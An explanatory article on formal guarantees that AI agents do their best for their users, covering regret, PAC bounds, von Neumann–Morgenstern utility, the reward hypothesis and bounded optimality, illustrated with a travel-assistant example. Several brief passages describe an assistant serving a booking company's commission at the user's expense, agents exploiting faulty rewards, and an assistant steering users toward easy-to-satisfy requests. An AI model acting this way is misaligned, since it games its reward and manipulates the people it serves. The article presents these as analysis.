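# Agents guaranteed to do the best their skills allow for their user

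## The user, the agent's skills and what a guarantee says

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Most agents of practical interest act for somebody, as a booking program acts for a traveller and a trading program for an investor. That person is the agent's user (called the principal in some papers), whose preferences define success. An agent can fail its user because it lacks the skill to bring about what the user wants, or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long worked on designs that provably avoid the second kind of failure. Their theorems have a common form but define "best" differently, sometimes so differently that an agent can meet one guarantee and badly fail another.

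### Agents, policies and skills

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes conventional software, whose behaviour a programmer fixes before it runs, from agents, which choose their actions at run time based on a goal and what they observe. Foster also distinguishes capability from authority. An agent may be able to spend money or delete a database but not have its user's permission to do so for the current goal.

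An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, in every situation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an agent from the outside, as a mapping from everything it has perceived so far to its next action, and leave open whether it reasons internally. They also place the utility function, the numerical score of how things turned out, outside the agent, though some designs contain a copy of it. So one can judge a booking program by the traveller's preferences even if the program doesn't represent them.

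*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, calls the term "skill" overloaded and defines it as a reusable procedure that the agent can call later, whether a piece of code, a written instruction or a learned component. *SoK* (2026) gives a formal definition with four components: a condition for when the skill applies, a policy to execute, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface for calling it. The finishing condition covers unsuccessful endings as well as successful ones. Likewise, a skill here is a policy that the agent can already carry out, even if it usually fails.

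### A travel assistant

Suppose a travel assistant can try to book one of three trips for its user. The figures are invented, and a failed booking is worth 0.

| Trip | Worth to the user | Chance of success | Expected value | Loss against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| B | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |

The expected value of an attempt is the worth of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up. Ten attempts at B bring nine trips on average, worth 63, or 6.3 per attempt. The worths must be on a scale that makes such averaging meaningful. On such a scale, giving C a 4 means that the user would be equally happy with C for certain or a 40 per cent chance of A. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms.

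B is the best choice given the assistant's skills, but it is worth 3.7 less than what the user would like most, which is trip A without any risk, worth 10. This difference is the skill gap, and the assistant can't remove it through good will or careful choosing. If the assistant books C instead, the user gets 4 and loses another 2.3. This is the avoidable loss, since the assistant could have prevented it with the skills it already had. The skill gap and the avoidable loss add up to the total shortfall of 6.

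Improving the assistant's skills does not always help the user. A becomes the right choice only when its success rate passes 0.63, because its expected value then exceeds B's 6.3. Training that raises A's success rate from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore does nothing for the user, since B is still the better choice. The same effort spent on B would have helped the user immediately, because each additional percentage point in B's success rate adds 0.07 to its expected value.

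### Decisions in sequence

Booking often takes more than one step, in which case the value of an action depends on what the agent can do afterwards. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five elements: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward (a number the agent receives at each transition), and a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much.

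Suppose a failed booking leaves time to try one different trip. The starting state is "nothing booked, two tries left", a failure leads to a state with one try left, and the reward is the worth of the trip that succeeds. Trying B and then C gives 6.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. Trying A and then B gives 2 + 0.8 × 6.3 = 7.04, more than any other order. A was the worst choice for a single attempt but is now the best first choice, although the assistant's skills haven't changed. If delay makes a trip worth less, with a discount factor of 0.9, starting with B is best again, since B then C is worth 6.66 and A then B about 6.54. The theory therefore compares whole policies, not single actions.

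*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with the same short title as the work just cited, describes regret as the difference in expected reward between the agent's policy and a reference policy. For a single booking, the regret of choosing C is the avoidable loss of 2.3. For many bookings, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) adds up the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy the agent used, over all episodes so far. An assistant that books C every time has a regret of 2.3 after one trip and 2,300 after a thousand. A learner counts as "no-regret" if its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

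One time in ten, trip B falls through and the user is worse off than with C, even though the assistant chose correctly. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a "pseudo-regret", which counts the expected shortfall of the learner's actions and leaves out random noise that the learner cannot control. By this measure, choosing B adds no regret even when the trip falls through.

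### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee of good behaviour is a theorem with four parts: a comparison class (the policies or programs against which the agent comes out best, or nearly best), a standard of value, the conditions assumed, and a strength. In Russell and Subramanian's recipe for a proof, the designer settles most of these before proposing a construction and proving that it works. The designer specifies the environment and the utility function first, then the class of machines. In their case, the comparison class is the programs that a given machine can run. Changing any of the four parts can change which trip is "best".

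Regret depends on the comparison class, the set of policies against which a choice is measured. An assistant that chooses B has no regret compared with the three attempts in the table, but it has a regret of 3.7 compared with every policy anyone could imagine, including one that always books A. The skill gap and the avoidable loss are thus the same kind of quantity, measured against different sets of policies. If B is removed from the class, perhaps because the user has forbidden night trains, C becomes the best. Permission also matters because the class could otherwise include policies that the assistant is able but not authorized to carry out. If the assistant could always secure trip A by charging it to the user's employer, it would have the capability but not, in Foster's terms, the authority. Including that policy in the class would make an honest booking of B look like a loss.

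A user can value options by their chance of reaching a threshold instead of by their average. Someone who needs a trip worth at least 8, and has no use for anything less, should want the assistant to try A, the only option with any chance of reaching 8. With a threshold of 5 the best choice is B, and with a threshold of 3 it is C, which never fails. Three reasonable users could therefore want different trips from the same table, and a booking company that scored the assistant by commission might want something else.

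The conditions are easier to overlook. B beats C only while its success rate stays above four sevenths, about 0.57. If a rail strike cuts the rate to 0.5, the value of B falls to 3.5 and C becomes the better choice. A theorem that assumed the old rate is still true but no longer applies. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs about the world also matters. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a friendly goal but a bad map that marks a highway as the destination, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic. Similarly, a travel assistant that wrongly puts the success rate of A at 0.7 will choose A, expecting 7 for its user but delivering 2 on average. It has maximised expected value by its own estimates and still caused an avoidable loss of 4.3.

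Estimates usually come from data, which adds further conditions. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, stresses the importance of how well past records cover the states that the desired policy would visit. If nobody in the booking logs tried trip A, the logs can't be used to estimate how often A succeeds. Steier notes that in the extreme case, consistent improvement from such records is impossible without further assumptions. A bound may also assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Applying such a bound to the features of an arbitrary neural network still produces a number, but that number can give unjustified confidence.

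The strength of the guarantee is the part of a theorem that needs the closest reading. An exact guarantee allows only B, while one with a permitted error of 2.5 also allows C, which is only 2.3 behind. Much of the learning literature uses "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, under which the learned policy comes within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ after a specified number of episodes. For a finite decision process with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, the number of episodes needed grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of episodes, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

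*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends PAC error when all the learning comes first and what matters is how good the finished policy is. Regret instead counts the losses while the policy is still changing. Steier objects to relying on regret because it suits cases where occasional mistakes are tolerable, and a clinical trial cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges.

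*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) constructs algorithms that satisfy a regret bound yet make infinitely many mistakes of a fixed size. In the travel example, suppose the assistant chooses B except on trips whose number is a perfect square, when it chooses C. After 10,000 trips it has made 100 errors, for a total regret of 230, or 0.023 per trip. Its average regret goes to zero as the trips continue, even though it never stops making errors. Another construction in the paper separates a guarantee "with high probability" from one "in expectation". If an assistant has a 95% chance of always choosing B and a 5% chance of always choosing C, it has zero regret with probability 0.95, but its expected regret is 0.115 per trip, however long it runs.

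### No minimum quality

A guarantee relative to the agent's skills does not ensure any minimum result for the user. A clumsy assistant might succeed at A, B and C only 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the time, giving expected values of 0.1, 0.14 and 0.2. If it picks C, it satisfies the strongest guarantee available, no avoidable loss, but its user nearly always stays at home. The assistant in the table violates the same guarantee if it carelessly books C, yet it gives its user twenty times as much. An agent with only one skill always satisfies the guarantee, however useless that skill is.

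The same thing happens in far more general theories. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a prior probability for every computable environment and maximises expected reward. AIXI had been proven Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The paper shows that in the class of all computable environments, every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival that departs from it at some point, there is a computable environment that gives full reward forever to an agent that follows the original policy at that point, and no further reward to one that departs from it. The rival does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment. The theorem about AIXI was therefore correct but did not rule out any policy, even that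 of an assistant that never books anything.

Requiring an agent to maximise expected reward rules out some behaviour, but how much depends on the prior. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which departing from that policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows the policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays above a small threshold, and because it never departs, it never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. When predicting bits, such an agent can get only a third of them right, worse than tossing a coin, while still maximising expected reward under its prior. Guarantees in the limit have a related weakness. An agent can approach the optimum by entering a trap, a part of the environment with poor rewards and no exit, where doing as well as possible is easy. For example, a travel assistant could irrevocably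 commit its user to one bad agency and then make the best bookings that agency allows.

A guarantee ensures a minimum outcome only if it specifies one. Foster distinguishes regret bounds, which compare an agent with the optimum, from satisficing criteria, which set a threshold that the outcome must reach. A threshold can be impossible to reach. For example, no way of choosing among the three single attempts gives the user an expected value of 8. On Foster's wider view of correctness, an agent may act reasonably given its information and resources and still fail.

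The relative guarantee is useful in its own right because it lets the user benefit when training improves the assistant's skills. If an assistant knows its skills' success rates and always picks the best skill, a new skill can never make the user worse off on average, because the best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of a smaller one. If training raises A's success rate to 0.7, such an assistant switches to A and gives its user 7, while one that books C out of habit still gives 4. This is a small case, and how competence and good aims combine in general is a harder question.

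Much of this depended on simplifications in the example. The assistant's choice was compared with only three trips, but the comparison might have covered every program its computer can run, or every strategy that is best in at least some circumstances. A reader of any such theorem therefore has to check which alternatives the agent is compared with. The reader also has to check whose measure of value the theorem uses. The 10, the 7 and the 4 came from the user by assumption, while real systems often have to rely on ratings, clicks or a designer's guess. Finally, the reader has to check what the agent is assumed to know. The assistant could read both the success rates and the worths in the table. Without the success rates, it would have to learn them by trying trips, and the user would bear the failures. Without the worths, it would have to ask which trip the user prefers or infer this from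 what the user does.

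## Whether a user's preferences can be written as a utility or a reward

The travel assistant's user gave their preferences as three numbers, which real users can't do. Real users can say which of two options they would rather have, and with some effort they can compare gambles, such as trip C for certain against an even chance of trip A or nothing. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which such comparisons determine a numerical scale. Much of the theory of ideal agents builds on their result, and reinforcement learning needs a further assumption about how preferences unfold over time.

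### Four axioms and a theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences. Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a toss of the same coin between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

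*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the theorem that preferences obey the four axioms if and only if some utility function's expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. If we double every worth in the travel example and add 10, then A, B and C are worth 30, 24 and 18, and a failed booking is worth 10. The expected values become 14, 22.6 and 18, so B still comes first, but the loss from booking C instead of B grows from 2.3 to 4.6. The size of an avoidable loss is therefore meaningful only once somebody has fixed the scale.

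According to the theorem, if the user's preferences obey the axioms and the assistant has the right probabilities, the option with the highest expected utility is one that the user would rank at least as high as any other. The theorem doesn't show that any actual user obeys the axioms, or that an agent needs a utility function inside it, so it has less to do with how to build an agent than its reputation suggests.

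### The argument from exploitation

Some researchers have tried to show something stronger, that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers trip A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap to a trip it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up 3 poorer with the same trip. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A capable agent would presumably avoid this, so it should obey the axioms, and then the theorem applies.

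Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, splits this "coherence argument" into three premises and rejects all of them. One premise is that every axiom has its own money pump, but continuity appears not to have one. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some bad outcome, and just as much to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller one. That is strange, but Bales doesn't count it as exploitation, because the agent isn't certain to lose anything it values. The example comes from Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits with a defence of all four axioms.

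Another premise is that capable agents will avoid exploitation. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the cycle above even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet such companies survive in highly competitive markets. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation and protects against only one kind of trickery. A swindler who lies about a hotel can still cheat someone whose preferences are consistent. Bales concludes that there may be some pressure towards consistency, mostly in situations an agent often meets, but no reason to expect full consistency.

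The remaining premise is that learning that an agent maximises expected utility would be informative. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) argues against this by showing that every policy maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes in its situation and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser in this sense. Even the agent in the money pump can be one, since, as Bales notes, its utilities might depend on time, with C better than A at the first trade and A better than B at the third.

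This is the most damaging objection for anyone who draws conclusions from the bare phrase "utility maximiser". An assistant that books C out of habit maximises the function that gives 1 to booking C, even though its user loses 2.3 on every trip. Bales thinks the claim regains some content if we restrict which utility functions are allowed. For a guarantee to a user, the only function allowed must be the user's own, and somebody must fix it before looking at what the agent does.

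### From utilities to rewards

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward at each step instead of one utility for the whole course of events. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

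The user's preferences are over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). These utilities can easily be turned into rewards by setting the reward at each step to the change in the history's utility at that step. The rewards then add up to the total change in utility. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may require a complete memory of the history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

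To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and t·h the history that begins with t and continues as h. The axiom requires that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t·h) − u(t·k) = γ(t) × (u(h) − u(k))

They state the axiom purely in terms of indifference between lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities, but this is what it comes to. The rest of the proof is short. Let k be the empty history, give it utility 0, and call the utility of the single step t its reward r(t). The equation becomes

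u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying it again to the rest of the history, one step at a time, gives a sum of discounted rewards. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. For example, let t be a day's delay with a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9. After the delay, a trip worth 10 is worth 8 and a trip worth 4 is worth 2.6. The difference between them shrinks from 6 to 5.4.

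The factor can shrink or remove a difference but can't reverse it, which rules out some ordinary preferences. For example, a traveller who likes variety may want to return by boat after going out by train, and by train after going out by boat. No reward for single journeys can express this, because the outward leg would have to reverse the ranking of the return legs. Rewards can express it if the description of each step includes the previous leg, so that "boat, after a train" counts as a different step from "boat, after a boat". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention keeping a promise as another preference that rewards can't easily express without adding this kind of detail.

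Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a company wants the best trips for its staff, provided that the average cost stays within 100. One trip is worth 5 and costs 50, and another is worth 9 and costs 150. The company prefers the cheap trip because the expensive one breaks the limit. Now suppose that whichever trip it picks has an even chance of being cancelled at no cost. The expensive trip then costs 75 on average, which is within the limit, and is worth 4.5 on average against 2.5 for the cheap one, so the company prefers the expensive trip. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function over outcomes can represent the company's preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals of this kind, which engineers often use, fall outside the hypothesis.

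Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that people are irrational. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that human choices systematically depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that goals are distinct from behaviour, so a person can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This is a fair defence of their theorem, but it is less help to a designer who has to infer the user's goals from their behaviour.

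So far the same party has held the preferences and done the maximising, but in practice a designer usually has the preferences and a separate agent learns. Bowling and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the histories consist of what the designer observes. The reward is then a function of the designer's observations, and the agent receives it as a signal from outside. For example, a travel assistant may see only a booking confirmation, while the traveller sees the hotel. If the traveller cares about the hotel, a reward may represent this preference, but nobody can calculate it from confirmations alone.

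The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone has written down the right reward. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that recovers the rewards and factors from preferences by sorting short histories and searching for break-even lotteries. A patient user could answer the algorithm's questions for a handful of steps, but there would be far too many questions for an assistant whose observations are web pages. The reward may also reflect the preferences of a designer who isn't the user.

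### What reinforcement learning guarantees

Some methods provably learn to maximise a given reward. The standard example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. For each pair of state and action, the agent keeps a current estimate of the discounted reward that follows if it takes that action and then acts optimally. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step's state and action a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discount factor times the highest estimate for the next state.

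Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if three conditions hold. The environment must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The fractions α used for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number.

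Single bookings of trip B show what the condition on α does. If α is 1/n at the nth attempt, the entry for B is the average result so far, which tends to 6.3. If α stays at 0.1, every failed booking lowers the entry by a tenth, so the entry never settles. If α is 1/n², the assistant stops learning too soon. The first attempt permanently keeps half the weight, so if it fails, the entry for B ends up at 3.15 on average. That is below the 4 for trip C, so the assistant may permanently prefer the wrong trip.

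The theorem concerns only the table and doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well while filling it. It also puts no bound on how long that takes. An assistant that must go on trying A and C forever will keep disappointing its user unless it tries them less and less often. The proof also doesn't cover agents that replace the table with a neural network, as nearly all large systems do.

The more basic limitation is that Q-learning converges to the policy with the most reward, which may not be the one the user prefers. Suppose the booking company rewards the assistant with its commission, which is 3 for trip A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The expected commissions are 0.6, 0.9 and 2. Q-learning will converge on C with probability 1, as the theorem guarantees, and the user will lose 2.3 per trip. The guarantee helps the user only if ranking policies by reward gives the same order as the user's preferences.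 Agents that find ways to exploit a faulty reward are a further problem.

Even with the right values for the trips, the designer still makes choices that should be the user's. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the discount factor isn't a fact about the environment and that agents with different factors may learn different policies. In the example with two booking attempts, trying A first was best without discounting, but trying B first was best with a factor of 0.9. An engineer who sets the factor to 0.9 to make learning more stable also makes the agent plan as if the user were impatient.

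Vamplew and colleagues propose keeping the reward simple and applying a separate utility function to it that reflects what the user cares about. One then has to decide whether to apply the function to each outcome or to the average. For example, a user may need a trip worth at least 6.5. Trip B is worth 7 when completed, so it meets that need nine times out of ten if the function is applied to each outcome. If the function is applied to the average, which is 6.3, B never qualifies.

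### Two jobs the user cannot rank

Many philosophers would give up completeness before any of the other three axioms. Suppose a user asks an assistant to help them choose between a job near their family and a more interesting job abroad. They have thought about it and prefer neither. Perhaps the jobs are equally good. The standard way to check is the small-improvement test, which here means adding a small raise to the home job. The user prefers the home job with the raise to the one without, so if the two original jobs were equally good, they should now prefer the home job to the one abroad. Often they are still as torn as before. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) treats this as a sign that the two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good.

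A single number for each job cannot represent these preferences. The user prefers neither the home job nor the job abroad, so the two jobs would need equal numbers. The home job with the raise needs a higher number than the home job without it, so it would also have a higher number than the job abroad. That would mean the user prefers the home job with the raise to the job abroad, which they don't.

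Some philosophers reply that the user has a ranking but doesn't know it. Wang calls this a minority view and disagrees, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the student would still find the choice hard even if he knew exactly what each option would achieve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

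A set of utility functions can represent a user who can't rank every pair of options, which a single function can't do. For example, one function might give more weight to career and another to family, and the user would prefer one job to another only if both functions ranked it higher.

| Job | Utility stressing career | Utility stressing family |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 6 | 8 |
| Home with a raise | 6.2 | 8.2 |
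| Abroad | 8 | 6 |
| Capital | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The raise improves the home job by both measures, so the user prefers the home job with the raise to the one without it. The job abroad is better than either version of the home job by one measure and worse by the other, so the user has no preference between the job abroad and either version. This matches the result of the small-improvement test.

With several utilities, the "best" option can mean one that no other option beats by every measure, or one that comes first by at least one measure. The first definition rules out only the home job without the raise, so the assistant may recommend any of the other three. The second also rules out the job in the capital. Mixed strategies explain the difference. A coin toss between the home job with the raise and the job abroad has an expected utility of 7.1 by both measures, which beats the 6.5 for the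 job in the capital. So if the user is willing to toss a coin, both definitions rule out the job in the capital.

Regret also becomes awkward to use, because each option now has a separate regret under each utility function. An assistant might choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 1.8 for the home job with the raise, 2.2 for the job abroad and 1.7 for the capital, so the assistant would choose the capital, which isn't the best option under either function. But this choice depends on the units. If we double all the career numbers, which the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern permits, the largest regrets become 3.6, 2.2 and 3, and the assistant would choose the job abroad. A guarantee of small regret across a set of utilities therefore needs a common scale, which the theorem doesn't supply.

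Vamplew and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the final choice of policy to a person. Their method learns a "coverage set", which contains an optimal policy for each utility function under consideration. In their example, a mining company can take a gamble that might lead it to break its contracts, and nobody can say how much the damage to its reputation would cost. The agent learns a policy for each of several estimates of that cost, and the managers choose one of the policies. "Best" here means that the agent already has an optimal policy for whichever of these utility functions the managers settle on.

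But a person isn't always available, and Wang doubts that agents built as optimisers can recognise when they need one. An agent that adds up weighted scores always gets an answer, because adding them assumes completeness. An agent that lists the options that no other option beats on every objective can't tell why several remain. They might be equally good, or incommensurable like the two jobs, or one might be clearly preferable to anyone who weighed the objectives. Wang thinks picking at random is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems out of place for a choice like the student's.

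Incomplete preferences can also leave the user worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the user has the home job with the raise, and their assistant may accept any swap that the user doesn't consider worse. It swaps to the job abroad, and later swaps that for the home job without the raise. The user ranked neither new job below the one it replaced, yet they have lost the raise. Gustafsson's defence of completeness rests on a money pump like this one. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley's answer is that the agent need only refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and Petersen (2023) formalised this as a rule. The rule blocks the second swap because the assistant has already given up the same job with the raise. Bales still suspects that the money pump for completeness works for predicting how advanced AI will behave. But Thornley's answer seems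 sufficient as advice to someone designing an assistant, provided that the assistant remembers what it has given up.

### Objections to preferences as the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and doubt that a user's preferences should be the assistant's standard at all. Under the opposing view, which they call "preferentist", an AI system is aligned with a person if it does as much as possible to satisfy that person's preferences. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), much current work makes a related assumption, that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values.

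One of their objections is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a bare ranking leaves the reasons out. Two travellers may both prefer the train to the plane, one because of carbon emissions and the other because of a fear of flying. An electric plane would suit only the first, but an assistant that had learned only their rankings couldn't tell which traveller that was.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. An assistant scored on satisfying requests has an incentive to talk its user into requests that are easy to satisfy. Using a separate reward for each kind of request doesn't remove the incentive, because the agent still gains by steering the user toward the kind with the higher reward. They suggest making the agent's preferences deliberately incomplete. The agent would have complete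 preferences about how to carry out any given sequence of requests but none between different sequences, so it would have no reason to steer the user from one to another. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

Expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent. Cruel preferences can meet that requirement, and so can preferences that someone adopted because oppressive conditions left them no alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. For a personal assistant, the standard would be an ideal of what a good assistant does. They accept a single numerical reward in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as travel planning.

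Preferentists answer that the assistant should aim at informed preferences, the ones the user would have with better information and more reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report this answer and accept it in part. It deals with simple mistakes, such as asking for a hotel without knowing it has closed, but it doesn't obviously deal with people whose values really change. Someone who takes up an art form to learn to appreciate it will later have preferences they don't have now, and neither set is better informed than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that informed preferences can't settle which set the assistant should serve.

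The objections count less against the theorems than against how people apply them. The theorems require a ranking, but it can come from any source, so a negotiated standard could provide it. If that standard left some options unranked, the designer would again need a set of utilities.

Part of the disagreement may also be about words. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that "human preferences" is a flexible expression and that some of the agreement on it as a target is merely verbal. This ambiguity matters for a guarantee. A traveller may ask for trip C only because they have never heard of trip B. Booking C is the best the assistant can do if the traveller's preferences are the ones they have now, but it is an avoidable loss if they are the ones the traveller would have after a minute's explanation.

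## The best program a limited machine can run

Even if the travel assistant knows its user's utility function and the success rate of every skill, it needs time to work out what to book. With three trips the arithmetic is easy, but with thousands of connections the last seat may sell while the assistant is still comparing them. An essay on the website Edge makes the same point about pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision isn't much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

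A theory that defines the best action but leaves out the computation needed to find it sets a standard that no computer can meet. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed judging an agent's program instead of its actions. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if no other program its machine can run would do better.

### Four kinds of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare this with three older ideals. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. It can lack information, but it must calculate instantly, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

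An agent with calculative rationality eventually returns the action that was right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has this property. It finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it loses on time.

An agent with metalevel rationality makes each decision by carrying out whichever computations lead to the best result after allowing for the time they take. The statistician I. J. Good applied this idea to chess programs, which must choose which positions to examine in the time allowed for a move. But choosing what to compute also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

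Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer chooses the program before the agent has to act. The definition is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l. Delays need no separate penalty, because the utility already depends on when the machine acts.

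A perfectly rational agent maximises the same V, but over every possible mapping from perceptions to actions, including those that no program could carry out in time. A personal computer with 8 megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them, though nobody knows which, has the best expected score in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters.

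Limits on a machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players without computational limits repeat the game a known number of times, the only equilibrium is for both to betray each other every time. Abraham Neyman proved that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

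### Choosing under a deadline

Their own proofs concern a simple kind of agent that faces a series of separate decisions. Their example is a mail-sorting machine, which must read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The agent has a stock of decision procedures. Each one takes a fixed time and recommends an action, and its quality is the expected utility of following that recommendation. A program is a list of procedures, which the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

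If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the result's value by c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. In either case, running a worse procedure first would gain nothing.

It can help a lot when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose an airline will withdraw its offers at some moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and will send a warning that leaves just enough time to accept one. The assistant has a fast procedure that takes 1 second and has a quality of 0.6, and a slow one that takes 4 seconds and has a quality of 0.9. These figures are invented, and quality is measured on a scale where the best offer is worth 1 and no booking is worth 0.

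The fast procedure finishes before the warning 90 per cent of the time, so alone it scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The slow one finishes in time 60 per cent of the time, so alone it also scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the assistant runs fast and then slow, it has the fast result from second 1 to second 5 and the slow result after that, which scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69. The user gains 0.15 with the same procedures and the same machine. In the reverse order the score is still 0.54, because the fast result is useless once the slow one is ready.

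Now add a medium procedure that takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Fast | 0.54 |
| Slow | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.56 |
| Fast, medium | 0.61 |
| Medium, slow | 0.64 |
| Fast, medium, slow | 0.67 |
| Fast, slow | 0.69 |

The medium procedure is the best one to run alone, but the best program doesn't include it. After the fast procedure has finished, running the medium one adds little and delays the slow procedure's result by 2 seconds. A designer who started with the best single procedure and added others to it would therefore miss the best program.

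So the designer has to compare whole lists. Russell and Subramanian first show that some optimal list runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, since running a worse procedure after a better one only wastes time. The designer then only has to choose which procedures to include, but with 40 procedures there are still about a trillion possible lists.

Dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems, avoids going through them all. Let S(i, t) be the highest score of any list that ends with procedure i at time t. If procedure i takes time tᵢ and has quality qᵢ, and P(t) is the probability that the deadline has come by time t, then

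S(i, t) = max [S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) × (1 − P(t))], over all procedures k that are worse than i

The last term is i's improvement over k, multiplied by the chance that i finishes in time to be useful. In the example, fast alone scores 0.54. Slow improves the quality by 0.3 and finishes in time with probability 0.5, so adding it raises the score by 0.15 to 0.69.

This method provably finds an optimal list for any distribution of deadlines. The computation it needs grows as n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. L can be very large, but for uniform and exponential distributions the computation depends only on n and grows no faster than n³.

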